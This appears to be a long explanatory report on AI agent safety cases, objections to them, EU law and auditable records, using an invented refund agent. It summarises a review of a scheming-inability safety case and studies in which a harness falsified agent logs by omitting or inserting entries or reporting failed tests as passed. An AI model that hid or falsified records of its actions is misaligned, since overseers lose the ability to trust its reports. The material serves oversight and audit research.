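On the diagram, a dashed arrow runs from the challenge to its target, and a cross marks a target that the challenge has defeated. The target can be any element or any arrow, including the arrow of another challenge, so the author can object to an objection. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that people easily attack sound evidence when the fault is in how the author used it. The gateway test, for example, gave a true result for refunds sent one at a time. An objection about simultaneous refunds should therefore point to the arrow between the test and the goal. (The standard also uses "rebut" and "undercut" in its own way, for challenges by argument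 and by evidence.)

Under the GSN standard, authors should use expert judgement to decide how far a defeat affects the rest of the argument, and record their reasons. Without G3, the calculation for the top goal fails, but an argument with several independent kinds of support might still hold without one of them.

People must also decide when a challenge takes effect. In the standard's worked example, a goal counts as defeated as soon as someone challenges it, but the standard also allows a process in which the doubt stays open until someone resolves it. If the shop ties the agent's permission to the diagram, one employee could stop the agent with a weak objection when challenges take effect immediately. But if a manager had to rule on each objection first, he could leave a good one unanswered for months.

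A list of separate doubts can also hide how they combine. A counter-case addresses this with a structured argument against the original one, often for the opposite conclusion. For the refund agent, the top claim might be "Losses will exceed what the firm has accepted", supported by these steps. A fraudster finds a wording that works and posts it online. Attempts rise from 20 a week to hundreds a day, and the agent pays out its full $5,000 every day. Staff check only a sample of refunds once a month, so nobody notices for weeks. Each step relies on an assumption or a gap that looked minor alone.

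Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used counter-cases on a real argument. Google DeepMind had published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. They wrote three counter-cases:

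- The test results do not establish that the model lacks the dangerous abilities.
- The argument relies too much on human oversight.
- It offers evidence about the model but none about the company's own processes and organisation.

All three argue that DeepMind's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, though none concludes that the model is dangerous. Their argument is enough to show that nobody should rely on the conclusion for a high-stakes decision.

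The reviewers' most concrete objection was to DeepMind's premise that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which it argued that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. They gave two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. These cases show that ordinary oversight can let a single disastrous change through without anyone being stealthy. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur could find such a change and get it approved.

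Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a closely related method, the "risk case". They object that AI researchers have recommended it without much discussion, although authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected it. In practice, a team asked to argue against its own system may write a weak counter-case that is easy to refute. The DeepMind review avoided this because outsiders wrote the counter-cases, aiming to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

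### Who is able to object

A safety argument is contestable in practice only if challengers have access to it, a right to object, and enough competence and time to use that right. Someone must also have a duty to answer objections, and someone must have the power to suspend the permission if the answer is inadequate. Here is how three possible challengers to the refund permission would fare.

| Condition | Engineer at the shop | Customer refused a refund | Outside regulator |
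|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the argument | If the shop shares it beyond the team that wrote it | None | On request, within its remit |
| Right to object | Informal, and perhaps risky for her career | Only about her own refund | Yes |
| Competence and time | Knows the gateway, but has other work | Knows her own case, but has little time for a $60 dispute | Has experts, but many firms to watch |
| A duty to answer her or it | Only if the shop creates one | Sometimes, about her own refund | Yes |
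| Power to suspend | Usually none | None | Sometimes, after a formal procedure |

The engineer is the most likely of the three to find a technical fault, and the shop can supply the conditions she lacks fairly easily. It could name someone outside the support team to receive objections and set a deadline of five working days for a written answer. If nobody answered by then, the gateway would send every refund to staff for approval. An objection alone wouldn't stop the agent, but a manager couldn't defeat it by ignoring it. An employee who dislikes the agent could still file the same complaint every week, so a repeated objection should have to include a new fact.

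The customer has a different problem because the safety argument covers only money that the agent wrongly pays out. The replay test likewise included only tickets on which the agent chose to pay. An agent that refused every request would satisfy the top goal, since it would make no wrong refunds and lose nothing to fraud. Her complaint that the agent wrongly refused her $60 therefore defeats none of the claims. She would have to challenge the scope of the argument and persuade the shop to add a goal about wrong refusals. The finance director, who signed for the losses, has little reason to notice that the goal is missing.

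A regulator has more formal power but may know very little about the agent. For example, a European data protection authority can demand information from the shop and ban it from processing personal data in a particular way. But the authority has no particular interest in the shop's fraud losses, and it may never hear of the agent unless someone complains.

Reading the argument may not be enough to contest it, either. The reviewers of DeepMind's published safety case had no definition of "severe harm", so they made up their own, which included losses above $1 billion. They didn't know which employees would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

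### What EU law gives the customer

Suppose the customer lives in France. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

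It is doubtful whether a refused $60 refund is significant enough. The GDPR's examples are an automatic refusal of online credit and automated recruitment. She could argue that the refusal has a legal effect because consumer law entitles her to the money. A small sum may not rule out protection. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied the right to an explanation to a customer in Austria who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

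Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Customer refunds are not on the list, so Article 86 probably does not cover this customer's case. If a lender had refused her a loan, she would be entitled to an explanation, but Article 86 itself would not require the lender to reconsider.

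Both articles concern decisions about one person. Neither entitles the customer to read the safety argument, see the test results or dispute the $100 limit. If a staff member reviews her case and pays the $60, her dispute is over, but the agent keeps its permission and the next customer with the same problem has to raise a new dispute.

### Openness, security and trade secrets

Firms have good reasons to keep safety arguments private. An honest argument describes the system's weak points, and a fraudster who read the refund agent's would learn that nobody has tested photographs and that staff check only a sample of payments. The model supplier may have spent heavily on its tests and not want competitors to copy them. Authors who expect strangers to read their argument also have a reason to leave out their doubts, which makes it less useful inside the firm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues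 worry that even fair public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases.

Publishing a safety argument lets outsiders raise doubts that insiders miss. The DeepMind review was possible only because the company published its argument. Secrecy also protects the shop less than it may think, because fraudsters can probe the refund agent every day by sending it tickets. Secrecy mainly excludes honest outsiders, who have no reason to do that. A firm that decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish will also be tempted to classify its embarrassing weaknesses as security matters.

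The shop could avoid much of this conflict by publishing some parts of the argument and withholding others. It could publish the agent's limits, the kinds of harm it considered and how to object, none of which would help a fraudster much. Customers could then notice that wrong refusals are missing from the list of harms. The shop could withhold the untested attack methods until it has tested them. For material that must stay confidential, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and where possible give trusted outside reviewers controlled access.

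The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the Austrian case. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the firm's. This is better than letting the firm choose its own "trusted" reviewers, because it could choose lenient ones.

### Language models as authors and critics

Reviewing an argument takes expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write arguments or parts of them, and six proposed using them to find defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described any study of how well this works.

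One of those studies used a model to search for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Human assessors compared the model's output with defeaters that people had written, and the study reported complete matches for more than half. Graydon and Lehman point out that the published examples used in such studies are older than the models' training data, so a model may be reproducing text from that data. The examples are also small compared with real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had yet shown that the tools work.

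Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested models as reviewers of complete arguments. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four GSN cases, including one for a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. Four review criteria, three styles of instruction and five repeats produced 960 reviews in total. One of the researchers then rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For informativeness, the models averaged between 2.65 and 3.65 with brief instructions, and between 1.1 and 2.05 with step-by-step instructions.

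The models still produced false details, such as citations of elements that weren't in the diagram. Agreement between their ratings of the arguments was little better or worse than chance, with scores between −0.16 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-R1 usefully flagged that nothing supported the goal that the pump's designers had dealt with overdoses, but ordinary software can find an unsupported goal too. The experiment had no expert reviews to compare with, so it can't show how many faults in reasoning the models missed.

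*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines whether experts agree on which generated objections are good. It uses 172 defeaters that GPT-4 wrote for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. In an earlier study, two reviewers had rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement on the same kind of scale ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, they gave the same rating in 42 of 75 cases (56%), about as often as chance would predict.

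Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate defeaters, mostly using ones the two reviewers agreed about, and tested it on the disputed ones. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1. This score appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct, because the same program scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The program also gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, compared with 102 and 125 for the two reviewers, so its ratings are little help in choosing between defeaters.

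Rohlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Odu and colleagues, who found safety cases drafted by models "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls tools for finding defeaters promising but limited in coverage. All the models named in these experiments are at least a year old, and current ones would very probably do better. But a better model would not settle the disagreement between experts, because researchers can't measure the improvement without an agreed standard.

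Persuasive safety arguments now take little effort to produce, whether they are good or bad. A long, careful document used to be at least weak evidence that its author had thought about the problem. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people write good cases because of the struggle or in spite of it. If people learn about their system through the struggle, a tool that removes it may improve the document but leave the team knowing less about the system. Graydon and Lehman go further and say that the thinking can't be automated. That seems too strong as a claim about what models can do, but the finance director accepts the risk, and she can't do that sensibly unless she has followed the reasoning herself.

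When arguments take little effort to write, it is also easier to keep submitting new ones until one is accepted. A head of support who wants a $250 limit can have a model write an argument for it in minutes, and another if the finance director rejects the first. By the tenth draft, the director is reading the version most likely to persuade her, which may not be the one best supported by the evidence.

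Objections also become quick and easy to produce when an engineer can ask a model for a counter-case, which helps challengers who lack time or expertise. But a person still has to decide whether each objection matters, and at 15 minutes each, 172 of them would take 43 hours. A duty to answer every objection would become unworkable, so the shop could require a named person to read and vouch for each one before anyone has to answer it.

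A model can describe a gateway test in a few seconds, but someone still has to run the test on the live gateway to get evidence. The finance director should therefore look at the test results before she reads the argument based on them. She could also ask a model from a different supplier to look for flaws in the argument, then raise the best objections with the head of support in person. She shouldn't sign if the head of support can't explain, without the document, why 300 failed fraud attempts support a 1% limit.

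## Audit: which records can settle a claim about an agent

The refund agent's safety argument depends on the gateway blocking refunds over the limits. Engineers have tested this, but in October the finance director may want to know whether the agent kept to its limits in September. She can ask an auditor, who did not watch the agent work and so has to rely on records. Those records may not settle the question, even if nobody has tampered with them.

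### What makes a claim auditable

Firms make many claims about their agents that sound easy to check, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a claim like this until its author makes it more precise. They call a claim auditable when the author has specified four elements before the audit begins:

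- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The idea comes from professional auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, practitioners check before accepting a job that the criteria are suitable and that they can get the evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies no policy, period or record. Agreeing in advance on how the evidence will decide the claim also makes it harder for a firm to reinterpret the claim if it dislikes the result.

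If the claim is that every action met a policy, the auditor can reach three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records show that they captured every action, and each action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

Here is how the invented shop might write its claim about September.

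| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as first stated | "The agent never exceeds its refund limits." |
| Policy and version | Record 14. A person must approve any refund above $100 before the agent issues it. The agent's refunds may not exceed $5,000 a day. |
| Actions and period | Every refund that the support agent issued from 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log (written by the agent's own software), the payment log (written by the gateway) and the approval log (written by the system that staff sign in to) |
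| Decision rule | Contradicted if the payment log shows a day above $5,000, or a refund above $100 for which a complete approval log has no earlier approval. Supported if the payment log covers every refund and all of them comply. Otherwise undecidable. |

Engineers had already found that ten refunds arriving together could take a day's total to $5,900, and the finance director accepted the extra $900. But Record 14 still has a limit of $5,000, so a single busy afternoon could make the claim false. The shop should either change the policy before the period starts or expect to fail the audit.

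### An agent that emails documents

Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people. They invented the records to teach the method and did not run an agent.

The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant for each such email, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The auditable claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

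Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The example covers five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent. |
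| B | Three logs that agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and a person's approval from four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy. The auditor still has to match all the others. |
| C | A delivered email with a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted. |
| D | An email for which the agent logged no grant, from an hour whose server log the firm lost while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
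| E | A signed agent log that passes every check and lists three emails, and a gateway log with four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The employee in state C may well have wanted to send the email, but the confirmation shows only that the agent's software logged a click under the employee's account, and the policy required a grant. The auditor can reject the claim on the basis of this one email because the claim covered every email.

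The missing grant in state D can't be counted as another violation, because the lost log may have contained a grant. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. This is fair to an honest firm, but a firm that has broken its policy would rather lose the log and get "undecidable" than keep it and get "contradicted". A customer or regulator who relies on such audits therefore needs some penalty for losing records.

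In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The gateway could have settled this by recording which program sent each message. Real audits would probably often be unable to tell which of these happened, because many organisations run agents on shared service accounts.

Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach correct verdicts. They suggest planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, and scoring the auditors' answers.

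### Why an agent's own log can't support the claim

State E is an instance of a general result that Zhao and colleagues prove from a few assumptions. They assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out but never invents any. Independent writers, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter these records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner really gave it. A decision rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

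Suppose the shop's auditor has nothing but the agent's log, which lists 800 refunds that all kept to the limits. At least two histories of September fit this log:

1. The agent issued those 800 refunds and no others, so the claim is true.
2. The agent issued those 800 refunds. One night the gateway's limit failed, and the agent also issued a $400 refund that nobody approved and that it did not log. The claim is false.

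The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". The same is true of any log that contains no violation, however long or detailed, because the agent could have left one out. A sound rule that uses only the audited party's records can therefore never return "supported".

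Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. Suppose the claim is that an agent issued no refunds without approval in a given month. If the payment log shows that the agent issued a $400 refund that month, and a complete approval log has no approval for that refund, the claim is false whatever else happened that month.

The result applies only to sound rules, which can never be wrong. Real auditors accept a small chance of error and often check only a sample, and Zhao and colleagues don't consider sampling. A finance director who has good reason to trust her support team can take a clean log as some evidence that the agent behaved properly, but the log can't prove it to someone who doesn't share that trust.

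Some of the assumptions are also optimistic. Gateways have faults, and a thief with a manager's password can approve a refund in her name. The impossibility result would hold even without the assumption that the audited party never invents actions, since more histories would then fit the same log. But the auditor could no longer treat an entry in the agent's log as proof that the action took place.

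Whether a record's keeper counts as independent depends on who is checking. A finance director checking the support team can rely on a payment log that the IT department keeps. A regulator checking the whole shop can't rely on that log if the shop's staff can edit it, and would need records from the bank or the payment company.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this proof. An auditor can soundly reach a verdict of "supported" only if all three hold, but meeting them does not guarantee that verdict.

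The first is an independent record of every action. An auditor compares it with the agent's log to find payments that the agent didn't log and logged refunds that the gateway never paid. The comparison works only if the agent can't get around the gateway. The shop's safety argument assumes that the agent has no other way to pay out money, so if someone later lets the agent issue gift vouchers, the payment log won't include them.

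Products that check an agent's actions often depend on the software running the agent to call the check every time. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such product, which compares each action with a policy before the action runs and signs a record of the decision. The sample policy for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. An action that skipped the check would leave no signed record. The paper states this limit openly, although Uchibeke's company sells the product.

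The second condition is an approval tied to the action's exact details. Suppose an agent paid a $1,200 refund and the approval log contains only "manager approved refund, 14:02". Without the amount and the order number, the auditor can't tell whether the manager approved that refund or one for $120. A person doesn't have to approve each refund separately. Zhao and colleagues prefer one approval for a clearly defined batch, because people who approve every action one at a time may stop thinking about them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly every permission prompt, which is consistent with that concern.

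Even a perfect approval record does not show what the approver understood.

The third condition is to check completeness (every action was logged) separately from integrity (nobody has changed the entries). Engineers protect integrity with signatures and hash chains. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data does. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks every later link. A writer who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so an outside party should hold a copy of a recent one. But these methods don't reveal an action that nobody logged. In the history with the unlogged $400 refund, every signature and link in the agent's log is still valid.

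### Testing a log kept outside the agent

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between integrity and completeness on coding agents. The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated the hashes from the false entries.

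The researchers also kept a log outside the harness. A separate process recorded all traffic with the model, every program that started, and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods.

That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they settled the rules for comparing the logs before running agents 84 times with a model from a different supplier. They then copied 66 of the resulting logs and changed one item in each copy. The comparison found 64 of the 66 changes and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

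In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 changes, but with only the exceptions the researchers had planned in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends to the model. The researchers then added more exceptions, which reduced the false alarms to one. An organisation that adopts this method will probably need some time to adjust the rules to its own log format before an auditor can rely on them.

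Reading one log more carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered logs to three AI models and a panel of people, and asked whether someone had changed the logs.

| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
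| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models identified the fault the coding agent had worked on, so they understood the logs well. Newer models may be better at noticing clumsy changes, but a careful omission leaves no trace in the log.

Logs can be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that it had rejected replies in this way, or for one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

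The reliability of an outside log also depends on where it gets its information. In 14 further runs, the researchers set up a harness to report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own log. The outside record of messages then contained the same false report. The record of programs exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change, because it included the code that the test program returned when it finished. A copy of the refund agent's conversations is therefore not enough. If its software reports a $40 refund to the model when the gateway paid $400, only a record from the point where the money moves will show the difference.

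These experiments involved five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest. They partly checked this assumption against the model supplier's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. A regulator that distrusts the shop could also ask the model supplier for its copies, if it keeps any.

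### Refusing actions that nobody can record

An independent log can also lose entries when its database crashes. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives an example in which a service that checks an agent's actions allows a $450 refund, and the agent pays the customer. The service's database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The hash chain still passes its check because only entries at the end are missing, and an auditor finds nothing to show who authorised the refund.

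Shaw tested a service designed to prevent this. It saves each decision to disk before telling the agent whether to go ahead. If the save fails, it returns an error instead of the decision. The organisation chooses in advance how the agent's software responds to that error. The software can refuse the action (failing closed), or let it run and record that no decision was available (failing open).

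Shaw introduced one of 13 kinds of fault, such as crashing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk, in each of 65 test runs, and did another five runs without a fault. Each run lasted 75 seconds at about 30 requests a second, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. Afterwards, a separate program compared the service's responses to clients with its records. Across 155,946 requests, the service returned 125,112 decisions, and each appeared in the record exactly once.

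To confirm that this program could detect a loss, Shaw changed a database setting so that the service answered before the decision was saved to disk. Five crashes then lost seven decisions, at least one in each run, and the hash chains still passed verification every time.

The record can also contain decisions that the agent never acted on. The service recorded 287 decisions whose answers never reached the client. Another 4,548 answers arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the product's own client software would have timed out. An entry that allows a refund therefore does not prove that the customer got the money, so the auditor also needs the payment log.

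With this design, the agent stops whenever recording stops. The service refused 29,166 requests, or 19% of the total. Nearly all the refusals were due to the deliberate faults, since the service refused none of the 11,139 requests in the runs without one. Saving the record also took about 45% of the server's time for each decision when the load was light. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became long, and fewer if the database was slow or far away.

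This would barely affect the shop. At 200 refunds a week, an hour's outage would delay about one refund, and the speed limit would never matter. Refusing to act could be much worse for an agent that blocks stolen credit cards or shuts down overheating machines. For such agents, it may be better to fail open and investigate the gaps later. The organisation should choose deliberately and put its choice in the decision record, because the product Shaw tested fails open unless someone changes the setting.

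Shaw ran everything on one laptop, and wrote both the service and the program that checked it. Shaw did five runs for each kind of fault, which is too few to rule out rare losses. The results show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail in a large company.

### What laws and standards require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the names of the people who verified a match. Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log, so the agent's own software could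 apparently write all of it.

Shaw notes that Articles 19 and 26 require firms to keep these logs for at least six months, which is short for reviewing a permission. The permission in Record 14 also lasts six months, so a firm that kept logs only for the minimum time would start deleting the earliest ones just as it decided whether to renew.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of this understanding or awareness. A firm would need other evidence, such as how often reviewers catch planted mistakes.

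Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers replace the models in agents several times a year, so an agent's exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change. These rules probably don't cover the refund agent, since customer refunds are not on the list.

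Technical bodies are working on more detailed guidance, most of it still in draft. Zhao and colleagues compared several of these texts with the claims firms commonly make.

| Text | What it offers an auditor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft, July 2026) | Templates for documenting datasets and models | Whole systems, so there is no set place to document an approval step or a spending limit |
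| NIST AI 200-2 (draft, August 2026) | Guidance on evaluating AI systems, with a warning that benchmarks often measure only proxies | Whether a test result will hold in a new setting |
| IETF AIMS (draft, September 2026) | Tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields, and a rule that a click in the agent's own interface is not authorization | Details such as the recipient or amount, and the policy itself |
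| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026 edition) | A list of major security risks, with advice to log the details that determine an action's effect | Which records would settle a particular claim |

AIMS is a draft from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of the draft's authors, AIMS combines identity standards that large systems already use, because the problem was fitting them together. AIMS requires tamper-evident records, but these can still be incomplete. For example, an auditor can't check whether an agent stayed within a $100 limit if the record shows the action but not the amount.

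Other drafts address these gaps, but they come from individuals and have no official standing. One, submitted to the IETF, requires that an outsider be able to detect omissions and verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact request the agent sent after authorization. For a refund, that request would normally include the amount.

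NIST's warning about benchmarks applies to permissions too. Zhao and colleagues tested rules, based on OWASP's guidance, for finding agents that have more access than their task needs. Across 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, the rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every agent as over-privileged scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources. A firm that reported only the 0.654 would therefore make its checks sound much more useful than they are.

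### When the agent follows a bad policy

Suppose the shop meets all three conditions and the auditor returns "supported" for September. Every refund above $100 had an approval for that exact amount, and no day's total exceeded $5,000.

The claim could still be true if the agent split a $400 refund into four payments of $100, refused customers who were owed refunds, or paid 2% of its refunds to people who were not entitled to them.

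The shop could write some of these concerns into new policies and check those. The payment log would settle a claim such as "No order receives more than $100 in total without approval" if each payment included an order number. No log can settle some other policies. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a rule that an email "discloses no identifying information", which requires someone to judge what the text means. A policy to "treat customers fairly" would be even harder to check.

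The records can show that the agent followed the refund policy, but not whether the finance director was wise to approve a $100 limit. That depends on how much money the shop is willing to lose to give customers faster refunds. The payment log can show how much the shop lost at the current limit, but somebody still has to argue that the loss is acceptable, and other people need a way to object.

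## How safety cases have failed, and whether they work

Industries such as defence and rail have used safety cases long enough to learn how they fail. The best-documented failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. It was complete by March 2005, and 18 months later a Nimrod caught fire in the air.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Afghanistan. After it refuelled in the air, leaking fuel reached an exposed pipe, which could be as hot as 400 degrees, and caught fire. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

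The official inquiry published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led it, later retold the story to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The aircraft's design and modifications, from the 1960s onwards, had put fuel where it could reach hot pipes. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody because people had come to see them as normal. From the late 1990s, the air force used the ageing aircraft more intensively while the Ministry of Defence was reorganising and losing funding.

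The Nimrod safety case was the best chance to find the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases and a ministry team wrote the third, according to an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

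The team handed over the finished document and signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. At that point, 40% of the risks were still open or had no proper remedy, including the one that destroyed XV230. The document did not address the missing fire suppression. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write it, and very few of them knew it existed.

All this rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. That record is real evidence, but it came largely from younger aircraft with lighter use. A shop that points to 4,000 past refunds without a disaster relies on the same kind of evidence.

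The organisation was responsible for most of these failures. A manager could have asked the ground crews to read the document, or refused to sign it while 40% of the risks were unresolved. The review concludes that if the authors had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. This conclusion is only a partial defence of the method, because people with enough skill and care might have noticed a hot pipe near a fuel leak without a safety case.

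The method also contributed, because a safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe, which suits authors who already believe it. The ministry had also commissioned this one decades after the system was designed. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that reconstructing the safety case the original designers should have written does harm. For an old system, they would look for hazards in how people use it now and decide which ones need attention first.

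### How a safety case turns into paperwork

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. He also recommended Kelly's article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which describes seven traps for authors. The two lists overlap, and four mechanisms explain nearly every item on them.

| Mechanism | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | Kelly's traps |
|---|---|---|
| The authors are far from the work | Routine outsourcing; no input from operators; digging through decades-old design papers; ignoring the effects of age | None |
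| The document becomes the aim | Too long; obscure language; trivial hazards treated like catastrophic ones; cost out of proportion to the risk; written only to comply | Setting out to produce a document; routine detail in place of an argument; dazzling diagrams |
| The conclusion comes first | Arguing that the system is safe without asking why it might not be | Making excuses for known defects; smoothing over rough edges |
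| Nobody tests or uses the document | Audits of the process only; documents left on a shelf | Documents left on a shelf; too few people with the skill to criticise |

All four could affect the invented shop's refund agent. For example, the people who write its safety argument may be far from the work, because the shop buys its model from a supplier and could easily buy the argument too. A consultant may know far more than the shop about how language models fail, but he won't know that some customers have five accounts, which any experienced support worker could tell him. A simple test is to ask two support workers to read the argument and name a way the shop could lose money that the argument leaves out.

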